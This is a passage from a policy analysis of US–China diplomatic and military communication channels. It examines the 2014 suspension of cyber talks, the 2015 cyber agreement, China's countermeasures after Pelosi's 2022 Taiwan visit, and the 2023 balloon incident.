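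How much they lost depends partly on what the group would have done. Officials had planned a second meeting within six months of the first, and at that pace the group would have met two or three times during the sixteen-month suspension. A group that met so rarely could not have handled an incident as it happened. In July 2014, for example, Kerry learned only minutes before a press conference that Chinese hackers had reportedly entered the files of the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. He had not raised it with his hosts. A working group might have discussed it months later, though nothing in the record of its first meeting suggests that China would have given a useful answer.

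Contact continued during the suspension. Painter told a Senate subcommittee in May 2015 that the US government regretted the suspension but had "continued to engage Chinese cyber experts" (*Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter*, 2015). EastWest Institute's *All Quiet on the Cyber Front?* describes several months of quiet dialogue between the two governments, which it attributes to their depending on each other too much for either to suspend all cooperation. About 150 people, including China's internet minister Lu Wei and a US under secretary of state, met at an industry forum in Washington, according to USC's *China, US re-connect on cyber talk*. A UN expert group produced another report on norms in July 2015, which both governments later welcomed.

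Washington lost a channel because of the indictment, but the channel had produced little, and officials found other ways to talk. The loss that Segal worried about is harder to measure. Regular meetings might have helped the two militaries understand each other's conduct in cyberspace before an emergency, and occasional conversations between experts are a poor substitute. Washington evidently thought a penalty was sometimes worth such a loss. In the same testimony, Painter said the United States had suspended its own cyber dialogue with Russia over Ukraine, an offence much less connected to hacking.

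### The agreement of September 2015

The talks resumed because of a presidential visit and the threat of sanctions. On 1 April 2015, Barack Obama signed an order that allowed his administration to freeze the property of people and organisations involved in serious malicious hacking. In June, ministers held another Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Kerry described a discussion of cyber theft without "any finger-pointing", and Yang called for cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that both governments wanted Xi Jinping's state visit in September to go well.

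At the end of August, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. According to RANE (2015), the White House was considering imposing them before Xi arrived. On 16 September, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*).

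Between these reports and the summit, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington. He was there from 9 to 12 September and met Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, and Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese side of the old group, but Meng supervised the police and security services, which could act against hacking.

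Obama and Xi announced their agreement on 25 September. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) lists four main commitments on cyber issues:

- Each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help over malicious cyber activity.
- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to give its companies a commercial advantage.
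- A group of senior experts would discuss norms of state behaviour.
- Ministers would hold a dialogue on cybercrime twice a year and set up a hotline for requests that ran into trouble.

The new dialogue was more practical than the working group. Ministers were to review whether each side had answered the other's requests properly and on time. The Attorney General was to be one of the American chairs, so Chinese officials would meet the head of the department that had charged the five officers. The Chinese participants would come from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet office. The White House named no military body among them, although the accused officers belonged to the PLA and the 2013 group had included both civilians and soldiers. The new dialogue may therefore have been a step back on military hacking, unless the senior experts covered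 it.

Beijing had also shifted its position on the substance. In June 2014, Segal recounts, Li Baodong, a vice foreign minister, rejected the American distinction between ordinary spying and theft for companies' benefit, calling it a double standard. Fifteen months later Xi accepted a pledge that depends on that distinction. The pledge was easy to make in one respect, because China had always denied stealing trade secrets and could promise not to do so without admitting anything. Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute wrote in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* that the agreements broke no new policy ground, but he thought them the best development on cyber issues between the two countries since the presidents' summit of June 2013.

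Sixteen months had passed since the suspension. The first ministerial meeting took place in Washington in early December 2015, more than eighteen months after the suspension, but the working group itself did not resume.

Washington had not dropped the charges. The FBI was still pursuing all five officers in May 2018, according to Security Boulevard's *The FBI's 10 Most-Wanted Black-Hat Hackers* (2018). Chinese ministers therefore returned to talks even though the condition that Chen and Li reported in 2014 had not been met. This fits poorly with Beijing's general position that talks resume once Washington corrects its mistakes, because the charges were the mistake Beijing had named. The change of name and format probably helped, because Chinese officials could attend a new dialogue that the two presidents had created without visibly returning to the one they had walked out of.

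Beijing refused to reopen the group for more than a year after the indictment, and Yang was still blaming American practices in October 2014. Its position shifted only in 2015, with the sanctions order and the approaching visit, so the indictment alone does not seem to explain the change. The friendlier tone in June also came before the reports that sanctions on China were imminent, so Xi's wish for a successful visit may have mattered as much as the threat of sanctions. The indictment could still have helped by making that threat believable, since Washington had already shown that it would act against Chinese officers and accept the consequences. This is plausible, but no public statement by Chinese officials confirms it.

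American sceptics complain that Washington restrains itself for the sake of meetings, but its use of sanctions here looks more like bargaining with a threat. Officials were reportedly preparing sanctions, and the state visit went ahead without them. However, Obama obtained a written pledge and a new dialogue. *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reports that when he announced a "common understanding", he also threatened sanctions on hackers who persisted.

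The ministerial dialogue lasted only as long as Obama's presidency. Ministers met twice more in 2016, in Beijing in June and in Washington in December. In April 2017 Donald Trump and Xi replaced it with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which held its first round that October. Neither government announced a second round during the rest of Trump's first term. The new dialogue lapsed as the two countries moved into a trade war, without either government suspending or cancelling it. A channel that lapses attracts less attention than a suspended one and can be harder to revive, because there is no announced decision to reverse.

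### Did the hacking fall?

A better channel would have been of limited use if China had kept stealing as before. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quotes security executives and government advisers who said in June 2016 that the Chinese government appeared to be keeping its promise. The main evidence was a FireEye report from that month, which found that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

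From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It drew on its own breach investigations, its monitoring service and the security products its customers used. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as cases where a group remotely entered a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

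Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three figures from FireEye's monthly chart of active compromises: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Dark Reading treats the first figure as the number of successful attacks that month, but an intrusion that lasted a year would appear in twelve monthly figures.

FireEye itself raised a reason to doubt that the agreement caused the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye described the agreement as one point in a longer series of changes and suspected that China might have arranged a further drop just before Xi's visit to avoid embarrassment.

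Still, the agreement may have helped to keep the decline going, though it cannot explain why the decline started. The number of active compromises fell by about 30 in the fifteen months to July 2015, then by at least 35 in the next ten months, even though the second fall began from a much lower number. The last figures are the least certain. Victims often discover an intrusion months after it begins, so a count published in June 2016 probably missed some that were under way in May.

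The decline began within weeks of the charges, so its timing fits the indictment better than the agreement. But Xi's reforms may also explain it. He was reorganising the PLA and bringing its cyber operations under tighter control. In February 2014 he took charge of a new party group on internet security, and his campaign against corruption threatened officers who used state resources for private ends. If some of the 72 groups had been stealing for private customers, which FireEye's account allows, the campaign alone could have reduced the count. FireEye credited a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and did not try to estimate the share of each.

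People watching at the time did not notice a decline. In October 2014 the FBI said that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese government had launched further attacks on American companies. Segal wrote at the end of the year that Chinese cyberattacks were continuing. Both statements are compatible with FireEye's count, since attacks can continue while their number falls, but they show how little anyone could have learned about the early effects of the charges when that knowledge would have been useful.

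FireEye's count also went beyond Xi's pledge, which covered theft for commercial advantage. The count included successful entries into public and private networks, whatever the hackers wanted. FireEye admitted that it often could not tell commercial theft from ordinary espionage, because some information, such as navigation technology, is useful for both. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or chemicals used in their production, though FireEye observed no theft of data in those cases.

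Some of the Chinese hacking may have moved to other countries. NDTV reported that Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab saw a flurry of new espionage from late 2015 against Russian government agencies and technology firms, as well as targets in India, Japan and South Korea. The groups used tools and infrastructure that relied on Chinese-language characters. If hackers switched from American companies to Russian ministries, attacks on the United States would fall but Chinese hacking as a whole would not. Washington might reasonably have considered that a success, since it had asked China to stop stealing from companies but not to stop spying.

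The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. By then, the dialogue in which American officials could have raised the complaint had not met for a year.

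## Does Beijing freeze the talks that Washington values most?

In 2014, China responded to the hacking charges by suspending talks on the same subject. But after Nancy Pelosi went to Taiwan in August 2022, it suspended talks on drugs, climate change and criminal cases, which were unrelated to her trip. Shattuck's explanation is that China did this to gain leverage. If he is right, China is more likely to suspend a dialogue when American officials show that they value it, for example by calling it a priority.

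### The eight measures

Pelosi was in Taipei on 2 and 3 August. On 5 August the Chinese government announced eight countermeasures, and the English text in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) keeps the two verbs of the Chinese original. The ministry was "canceling" the theatre commanders' talks, the DPCT and the MMCA meetings. It was "suspending" work in five civilian fields:

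- cooperation on returning illegal immigrants
- cooperation on legal assistance in criminal matters
- cooperation against transnational crimes
- cooperation on counternarcotics, or the control of illegal drugs
- talks on climate change

The ministry suspended "cooperation" in four of the civilian fields, but only "talks" on climate change. Blinken (2022), in *Joint Press Conference with Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo*, told reporters the next day that China had suspended "all climate cooperation" with the United States, which was a slight overstatement. China had not said that it would leave the UN climate negotiations or change its own targets.

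The DPCT was the most serious loss of the three military cancellations. Those talks had run since 2005 and had lately concentrated on crisis management, and Beijing had never cancelled them before, according to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. Beijing had already cancelled MMCA meetings more than once, and Admiral Aquilino had been waiting about a year to speak to his Chinese counterparts when Beijing cancelled the call.

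Beijing probably took its time choosing the eight items. Pelosi had planned to visit Taiwan in April but postponed the trip when she caught COVID-19. *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with more than a dozen American officials and analysts and about as many Chinese ones. It was a joint project of the United States Institute of Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a government-affiliated think tank. The Americans inferred from the speed of the Chinese response that Beijing had started planning it in April, which would have given it four months to consider which talks to stop and which to keep.

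### What Beijing left alone, and what it added

The list of talks that China stopped was much shorter than the Associated Press suggested when it reported that China was stopping "all dialogue with the United States on major issues". Biden and Xi had spoken by telephone on 28 July, and the ministry did not rule out another call. Blinken spoke to the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, at a summit in Cambodia on the day of the announcement. The ministry also did not mention the defence attachés at the two embassies, or meetings between experts outside government.

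Beijing also left some senior military contact in place. John Kirby, the spokesman for the US National Security Council, said the cancellations did not "completely eliminate" the chances for senior or even tactical-level officers to talk, according to Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022). The direct lines between defence ministers and between chiefs of staff still existed, although the Chinese did not answer them that week.

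Defence ministers were among the first to talk again. Austin met his counterpart Wei Fenghe in Cambodia in November 2022. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese, US defence chiefs agree to improve dialogue* reports that the two men agreed to improve communication and held to their positions on Taiwan. The policy talks, one level down, stayed cancelled for another fourteen months. The most political military contact therefore resumed before the more routine contact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing was simply waiting for a better atmosphere.

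The most important talks that Beijing left in place were those on the economy and trade. The Diplomat pointed this out immediately, calling them "arguably China's top priority in the relationship".

Besides stopping talks, Beijing began military exercises in six zones around Taiwan on 4 August. By the end of the next day, more than 100 warplanes and 10 warships had taken part, according to Chinese figures in the Associated Press' *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022). Japan said five Chinese missiles had landed in waters where Japan claims economic rights. Beijing also imposed sanctions on Pelosi and her immediate family, which the Associated Press called mainly symbolic. It summoned the Japanese ambassador over a critical statement by the G7 group of rich democracies, according to The China Project's *Beijing imposes eight countermeasures and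 sanctions Pelosi over visit to Taiwan*.

The Chinese interviewees saw the exercises as the clearest and strongest deterrent signal. They described halting the talks more as a statement about how the relationship should work. If they are right about their own government, Beijing relied on its missiles to discourage the next visit and froze the talks for some other purpose.

On 4 August, Washington tried to ease tensions by postponing a test of its Minuteman III, a long-range nuclear missile. The Chinese interviewees said that they had not recognised this as a signal until American participants in a Track II meeting pointed it out. But the foreign ministry knew about the postponement by the next day, when a reporter asked about it. Hua Chunying, a ministry spokeswoman, replied that the word "responsible" sounded "a bit awkward" when the United States applied it to itself. The ministry announced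 the same day that it was halting all eight channels.

### The argument over third parties

Foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying defended the measures in much the same terms as the defence ministry and said that China acted only after repeated warnings (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying’s Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*, 2022).

Five days later her colleague Wang Wenbin answered the objection that Biden had no power over Pelosi's travel. He said the visit took place with the administration's "connivance and support", that Pelosi had flown on an American military aircraft and that she had described the trip as official. Some Chinese interviewees accepted that Biden could not control Congress, while others thought he had influence and had declined to use it. Several Americans thought he had not wanted to use political capital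 to stop her when he needed her help with his domestic programme.

The Chinese interviewees gave a more general reason for stopping cooperation. The Biden administration had divided its China policy into competition, cooperation and confrontation. To Beijing, this meant that Washington expected help on drugs and climate while it supported Taiwan and restrained China elsewhere. Beijing rejected this arrangement by halting cooperation in unrelated fields. Nixon had used much the same argument against Moscow, so Americans cannot easily call it unreasonable in principle.

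US officials argued, with good reason, that suspending the talks would hurt other countries too. Speaking in the Philippines, an island nation exposed to rising seas, Blinken said that stopping climate talks "doesn't punish the United States; it punishes the world". He also said that cooperation on drugs and crime kept people safe in the United States, China and beyond, and that neither government should "hold hostage" matters of global concern. Deccan Herald reported that Kirby made the same point about climate.

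Chinese officials evidently thought the accusation about climate needed an answer, since at least three gave one within days. Xie Zhenhua, the climate envoy, told China Daily that the United States was "fully responsible" for the situation. *Climate vows stressed after US' false line* (Zhao, 2022) reports that Qin Gang, the ambassador in Washington, said the United States could not speak for the world.

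Wang Wenbin made the fullest case in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022). He said China would stay in the UN negotiations and keep its promises to peak carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. He also criticized the United States for sanctioning Chinese solar companies and for a recent Supreme Court ruling that limited the government's power to regulate greenhouse gases.

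Wang had a point about emissions, since suspending talks does not change how much coal a power station in Hebei burns. *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key* (Borenstein and Larson, 2022) cites experts who said that the policies already under way in both countries might matter more than the talks. But the two countries together produced nearly 40 percent of global emissions from fossil fuels, and an earlier breakthrough between them had made the 2015 Paris agreement possible. A long suspension could have deprived other countries of a similar deal, though a short one was unlikely to.

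The third-party argument is weaker for drugs. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid often made with Chinese ingredients, was mainly killing Americans. Few other governments would complain to Beijing if it stopped helping Washington with it, so Beijing could hold out for longer with little diplomatic damage.

### How the talks came back

Beijing reopened the eight fields at very different speeds. The table covers the five whose reopening is easiest to date and gives the first clear sign of it for each.

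| Field | Beijing's verb | First clear sign of return | Months after 5 August 2022 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspend | Biden and Xi's meeting in Bali, November 2022 | 3 | White House readout |
| Counternarcotics | Suspend | Biden and Xi's summit at Woodside, California, November 2023 | 15 | Shattuck |
| DPCT | Cancel | Meeting in January 2024 | 17 | Shattuck |
| MMCA | Cancel | Working group meeting in April 2024 | 20 | U.S. Indo-Pacific Command |
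| Theatre commanders | Cancel | Video call in September 2024 | 25 | Shattuck |

The figure for drugs measures the time from the suspension to the leaders' agreement. The new counternarcotics working group first met in late January 2024, nearly 18 months after the suspension. It is harder to date when cooperation resumed in the other three civilian fields, because officials handle deportations and criminal requests case by case, without a first meeting to mark the restart. American deportation flights to China were running again by the middle of 2024. The law-enforcement coordination that Biden and Xi agreed to at Woodside covered drug cases, so it restored at least part of the work on crime.

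After the climate talks and the meeting between Austin and Wei, the other channels might have reopened early in 2023, but the balloon incident that February set everything back. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister again until 16 April 2024, when he held a video call with Wei's eventual successor, Admiral Dong Jun (Olay, 2024, *Austin Meets Virtually With Chinese Defense Minister for First Time*). Some of the fifteen months in the drugs row are therefore due to the balloon incident, so the length of each suspension does not show how much Beijing wanted to punish Washington in that field.

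At Woodside, Biden and Xi ended the freeze by announcing the return of drug cooperation and all three military channels. They also made the first commitment to official AI talks, agreeing that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Beijing then took ten months to restore the military channels, beginning with a call in December 2023 between General C.Q. Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his counterpart. The theatre commanders spoke last, in a call that Aquilino had been seeking since before Pelosi's visit, so in that respect military contact ended up better than before the freeze.

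### What Washington gave in return

Washington made no public concession for the climate talks. Biden and Xi met in Bali in November and let their officials resume work, and climate talks and the defence ministers' meeting both returned that month. The party congress that gave Xi a third term had ended in October, so he no longer had to worry about looking weak over Taiwan ahead of it. American interviewees had suggested that domestic opinion and the congress pushed Beijing towards a strong response in August, and the timing of the resumption is consistent with that.

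Beijing did get something in return for resuming drug cooperation. In 2020 the US Commerce Department had put a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security on a trade blacklist over alleged abuses in Xinjiang. Washington removed the institute from the list in November 2023, around the time of the summit, and the working group met about two months later. This is the clearest exchange in the episode, but it is a strange one if the suspension was a response to Pelosi, because the blacklisting came two years before her visit and had nothing to do with Taiwan.

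The military talks are the hardest to explain as a trade. At the end of August 2023, Wu Qian repeated Beijing's list of obstacles: American support for Taiwan, patrols near China and the sanctions on Li Shangfu. In the South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*, he warned Washington to "have no illusions" that the Chinese military would carry on as if nothing had happened. Less than three months later, Xi agreed to resume the talks, although the patrols and the support for Taiwan continued. Washington did not lift the sanctions either, but they stopped being a practical problem once Beijing replaced Li with Dong.

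The Shanghai researchers believe that Washington also made quieter concessions over Taiwan itself. They say the administration worked in private to keep Kevin McCarthy, the next Speaker, from visiting the island, and Congress dropped some symbolic provisions on Taiwan from a bill. McCarthy met Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, in California in April 2023 instead. But the researchers attribute this restraint to the military exercises. The dates also fit poorly with a bargain over talks, since McCarthy's decision came at least seven months before Woodside, and Beijing did not reopen the military channels in the meantime.

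Xi did get a summit in the United States. As in 2015, when the two sides used a state visit to start new cyber talks, a leaders' meeting let Beijing resume contact as part of a general improvement in relations, without appearing to back down on the original dispute. That may have mattered more to Beijing than any single item on Wu's list. It would also explain why Wu could keep repeating demands in August that Xi did not insist on in November.

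### The freezes of 2008 and 2010

Beijing had stopped military contact over Taiwan twice in the previous fifteen years, both times because of American arms sales. The freeze that began in October 2008 lasted about five months. The next began in January 2010, and the first senior talks came ten or eleven months later. Beijing had also cancelled a trip by Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary, who went in January 2011 as part of what The Diplomat calls a broader attempt to repair ties. The military talks that Beijing cancelled in 2022 took longer to return, between 17 and 25 months.

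Gates complained in 2010 that "only in the military-to-military arena" did Beijing hold progress on security hostage. His complaint also shows that Beijing was limiting its retaliation to one field, answering an arms sale by stopping military talks. In 2022 Blinken used the same hostage metaphor for climate and drugs, which Beijing had not held hostage over the earlier arms sales.

The two older cases cannot settle the argument about leverage because they fit both explanations. Beijing might have stopped military contacts to hurt the Pentagon, which valued them, or because they matched the offence. The cases do show that Washington's wishes alone do not explain which talks Beijing stops. In 2010, Barack Obama's administration wanted Chinese help on many other matters, and Beijing did not withdraw all of it.

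The freezes grew longer each time, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend. A new president took office during the first freeze, which gave both governments an easy reason to resume talks. The balloon incident happened during the last one. The last freeze also followed a different kind of offence. Washington had sold arms to Taiwan for decades, but no Speaker had visited since Newt Gingrich in 1997, and Beijing's reaction to Gingrich had been fairly muted. Beijing may have wanted a punishment clearly different from the usual one.

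### Leverage and the alternatives

Officials tend to describe any channel as vital once they have lost it, so a fair test of the leverage claim needs evidence of what Washington wanted before August 2022. There is some evidence for climate and fentanyl. By then, John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, was the only cabinet-rank member of the administration to have visited China, and he had gone twice in 2021. Both Trump and Biden had made fentanyl a priority and obtained promises of Chinese help.

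Legal cooperation involved the cases of Americans whom China had detained or barred from leaving. Three of them had come home in autumn 2021, and an American official had said that China was becoming more willing to work on such cases and on the return of migrants. Biden's officials had also spent months asking for "guardrails", their word for arrangements to keep a dispute from becoming a conflict. The Diplomat pointed out all of these connections on the day of the announcement or soon after, before anyone knew which talks would be hard to recover.

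Beijing's decision to spare economic talks is even better evidence. It could have made its point about Taiwan more forcefully by stopping them, and American companies would have noticed. If China really "always views China-US relations systematically", as Scobell and colleagues report from the Chinese interviews, it should have suspended trade talks along with climate talks. The same passage says that China is open to cooperation when it suits China's interests, which largely explains the list.

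Beijing could suspend these talks with little harm to itself. It could go on cutting emissions as it liked without Kerry, and fentanyl was killing far fewer people in China than in the United States. Someone might conclude that Beijing simply chose what it could easily give up, with little regard for American priorities, but leverage also requires that the suspension do Beijing little harm. A government that stops something it needs badly will want it back before the other side gives way. Shattuck claims that the measures would hurt the United States more than China, which could be true only if they hurt China fairly little.

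The two explanations differ over how much Washington would notice. A government that only wanted to limit its own losses could have suspended obscure exchanges and attracted little criticism. Beijing also suspended climate talks, and for several days it was accused of harming poor countries. It had long enough to prepare that it must have known such criticism was likely. Legal assistance and transnational crime are more obscure, and a wish to limit losses explains their suspension well enough. The suspension of military contact is hard for either explanation to account for, because an accident at sea would endanger Chinese forces as much as American ones. It counts as a small loss for Beijing only if Chinese leaders thought the risk would worry Washington more than it worried them.

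Symbolism explains the military part of the list. Beijing regarded Pelosi's arrival on an American military plane as a violation of its sovereignty, and it had responded to earlier offences over Taiwan by cutting off contact with the Pentagon. Symbolism doesn't explain the suspension of talks on drugs or migrants, unless any cooperation with Washington counts as a symbol of good relations. But then it is again unclear why Beijing left trade talks off the list.

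So the evidence favours Shattuck on which talks Beijing chose to suspend, but much less on what Beijing could achieve by suspending them. Suspending a channel can punish the other side, or it can be a way to bargain for concessions in exchange for restoring it. The climate suspension served only as punishment. Climate was perhaps the issue with which Biden's officials most identified themselves, yet Beijing resumed the talks after three months with no visible concession in return, which was a poor approach if it had meant to bargain.

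Beijing first suspended the drug talks as a punishment, then bargained over resuming them. It may have treated the climate talks differently because governments around the world could blame it for halting them, and a UN climate conference was under way in Egypt when Biden and Xi met. The drug talks had no comparable international attention. Fentanyl was also a more urgent problem for American voters, and Beijing had a specific, modest demand that an administration could meet without changing its Taiwan policy. Beijing wanted much more on arms sales and patrols, and Washington did not change its position on them during the fifteen months of suspended talks.

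The claim that Beijing freezes the talks Washington values most is therefore too strong. Beijing spared the trade talks and contact between leaders, both of which Washington valued highly, and it cancelled a commanders' call that did not yet exist. It would be more accurate to say that Beijing protects the talks it needs and chooses among the rest partly by what Washington will miss. If so, American interest in a subject makes suspension more likely mainly when Chinese interest is low.

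Beijing's next refusal, in November 2024, affected only one meeting. It declined the Pentagon's recent request for Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to meet Defense Minister Dong Jun in Laos, and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. A senior American official doubted that explanation, noting that Beijing had earlier cited Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the balloon and sanctions (Military Times, 2024). In 2008 and 2010, Beijing had suspended military exchanges for months over arms sales. This time, although it had already halted nuclear talks over arms sales that July, it kept the routine meetings that had taken so long to restore. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings continued into Trump's second term.

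## Is a crisis line answered during a crisis?

After Beijing declined the meeting in Laos, Austin and Dong could still have met at a later summit. A call during an incident is harder to replace, because ministers may need to learn within hours what the other side's forces will do next. During the balloon episode of February 2023, China refused a call on the defence telephone link, though the United States had suspended a contact of its own the day before.

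### The balloon, day by day

NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada, tracked a Chinese balloon into American airspace over Alaska on Saturday 28 January 2023. The balloon drifted across Canada and reached the continental United States on 31 January, and Biden was briefed that day. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defence, gave this timeline at a hearing printed as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (2023). The balloon was 200 feet tall, and commanders advised waiting to shoot it down until it was over water because they thought falling debris was a greater danger to Americans than any intelligence it might collect.

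American diplomats spoke to Beijing about the balloon before the public knew of it. Wendy Sherman, then deputy secretary of state, recalls in the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation on the US Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2023) that she and Blinken summoned the most senior Chinese diplomat in Washington one evening. Kevin Chen writes in the RSIS commentary that Beijing did not answer the first American queries and then shared information slowly, apparently because it did not think the balloon was a big issue.

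On 3 February, hours before he was due to leave for Beijing, Blinken postponed his trip. The State Department had consulted Congress and other agencies. A senior official acknowledged China's statement of regret but called the balloon a clear violation of American sovereignty (Washington Examiner, *Blinken postpones Beijing trip following Chinese spy balloon controversy*, 2023). Blinken told Wang Yi that he would come "at the earliest opportunity when conditions allow" (Fortune, *China balloon cancels secretary of state high-stakes diplomatic trip*, 2023). The United States therefore began the first freeze, while the balloon was still in the air.

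Beijing replied mildly, and for about a day it was the side arguing for keeping communication channels open. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023) pointed out that neither government had ever announced the visit and said that China respected the American decision. The ministry also recalled that Biden and Xi had agreed in Bali to maintain contact at all levels, and asked diplomats to handle unexpected situations in a "cool-headed and prudent manner".

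On the afternoon of 4 February, an American F-22 fighter shot the balloon down about six miles off South Carolina. The Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, "immediately after taking action", according to a statement quoted in the South China Morning Post. China declined. This second freeze was China's decision, and the public learned of it only when the Pentagon disclosed it on 7 February.

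Two days later Tan Kefei, the defence ministry's spokesman, blamed the lack of a proper atmosphere on the American attack on a civilian airship. *China rejects US' phone call proposal* (Jiang, 2023) also quotes him saying that the attack "set a bad precedent" and that China reserved the right to use "necessary means" in similar situations.

Lieutenant General Douglas Sims of the US Joint Staff raised a related worry on the same day. A senator had proposed that the United States announce an immediate armed response to any deliberate violation of its airspace, and Sims warned him that American forces might then be treated the same way. Both militaries were thinking about what would happen to the next stray aircraft, a question Austin and Wei could usefully have discussed.

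Chen's view that a quick call could have solved the whole problem seems optimistic. Blinken and Sherman had reached Chinese officials before the shootdown, and Washington had heard Beijing's explanation and not believed it. The Pentagon did not request a conversation between the ministers until a week after NORAD first tracked the balloon, when it was too late to save Blinken's trip or prevent the shootdown. Jedidiah Royal, a Pentagon official responsible for the region, told the senators that Americans had also reached out during the flight, though he did not say at what level.

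### A spy balloon that may not have spied

Beijing said the balloon was a civilian craft used mainly for meteorological research, with little ability to steer, and that westerly winds had carried it far off course. The State Department disputed this, saying that photographs from U-2 reconnaissance planes showed equipment capable of intercepting signals. It also said that the manufacturer had direct links to the PLA and that China had flown such balloons over more than 40 countries (The Washington Times, 2023).

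American officials later qualified part of this. On 29 June 2023 Brigadier General Pat Ryder, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the balloon had not collected information while crossing the United States, according to Army Times' *DOD* (2023). Defence officials had already said it sent nothing back to Beijing. Ryder mentioned American steps to limit collection. Dalton had told the senators that these included protecting sensitive communications and covering some facilities.

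That September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Chinese balloon a spy balloon in CBS News' *The bizarre secret behind China's spy balloon* (2023), but said intelligence agencies had high confidence that it had gathered nothing. Technical experts who examined the wreckage found that nobody had activated its sensors over the continental United States. According to one leading theory, the balloon had been heading for Hawaii when high-altitude winds overpowered its motor.

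The balloon was probably carrying surveillance equipment, as Washington said, but it may have drifted off course by accident, as Beijing said. If so, Chinese officials may sincerely have thought that shooting it down with a missile was excessive. But they had called it a weather balloon, which gave Washington good reason to doubt the rest of their account. A phone call might have conveyed the true part of that account sooner without making it easier to believe.

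### Which contacts survived

Diplomats kept talking, although they mostly exchanged complaints. On 5 February Xie Feng, then a vice foreign minister, protested to the American embassy in Beijing that the balloon had been about to leave American airspace, according to the Associated Press article *China says Biden 'overreacted' by shooting down its 'civil unmanned airship'* (2023). Two days later China's chargé d'affaires in Washington protested to the State Department and the National Security Council, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. So Beijing was willing to speak to American officials about the shootdown while it was refusing to let Wei do so.

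Sherman told her audience on 15 February that the two governments had "never stopped communicating", in Washington or in Beijing. The climate channel was strained but still open. NPR's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) noted that the military talks Beijing froze in 2022 had not resumed. Blinken and Wang Yi still met in Munich on 18 February, after Blinken had postponed his visit to Beijing.

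When the moderator asked Sherman what conditions the visit required, she named none and said that US officials would reschedule it once they judged conditions right. Beijing's demand for a better "atmosphere" was no vaguer. Such wording lets either government resume contact when it chooses, without having to show that the other has met a demand.

High-level contact resumed in stages. By mid-June, CIA director Bill Burns and national security adviser Jake Sullivan had both met senior Chinese officials, according to Axios' *Blinken will make long-delayed China trip this week* (2023). Kritenbrink, who had arranged Blinken's original trip, also went to Beijing, and both governments spoke well of his visit, Taipei Times (2023) reported. Blinken visited in June and met Xi, a little over four months after the postponement.

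Sullivan's contact with Wang Yi became a regular channel. The White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024) announced that they would meet for the fifth time that August, in Beijing. This channel could handle the political side of a crisis, but Wang did not command ships or aircraft. Austin, by contrast, did not speak to a Chinese defence minister until fourteen months after the refused call.

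### The sanctions on Li Shangfu

Part of that delay had a separate cause, the American sanctions still in force against Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister in March 2023. The sanctions became an obstacle after his appointment, most visibly in June, when Li declined to meet Austin in Singapore. They cannot explain the refusal of 4 February, since Wei was still in office and Tan did not mention them.

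Beijing had a reasonable complaint, because a minister loses standing if he negotiates with a government that has blacklisted him. But Beijing knew about the sanctions when it promoted Li. The sanctions on Li also do not explain why talks that did not need him, such as those between theatre commanders, stayed suspended.

Beijing dismissed Li in October 2023, less than a month before Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks. That timing makes it hard to say how much the sanctions mattered. If Li had stayed in office and met Austin after the summit while still sanctioned, the sanctions would look like a pretext.

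### The collision of April 2001

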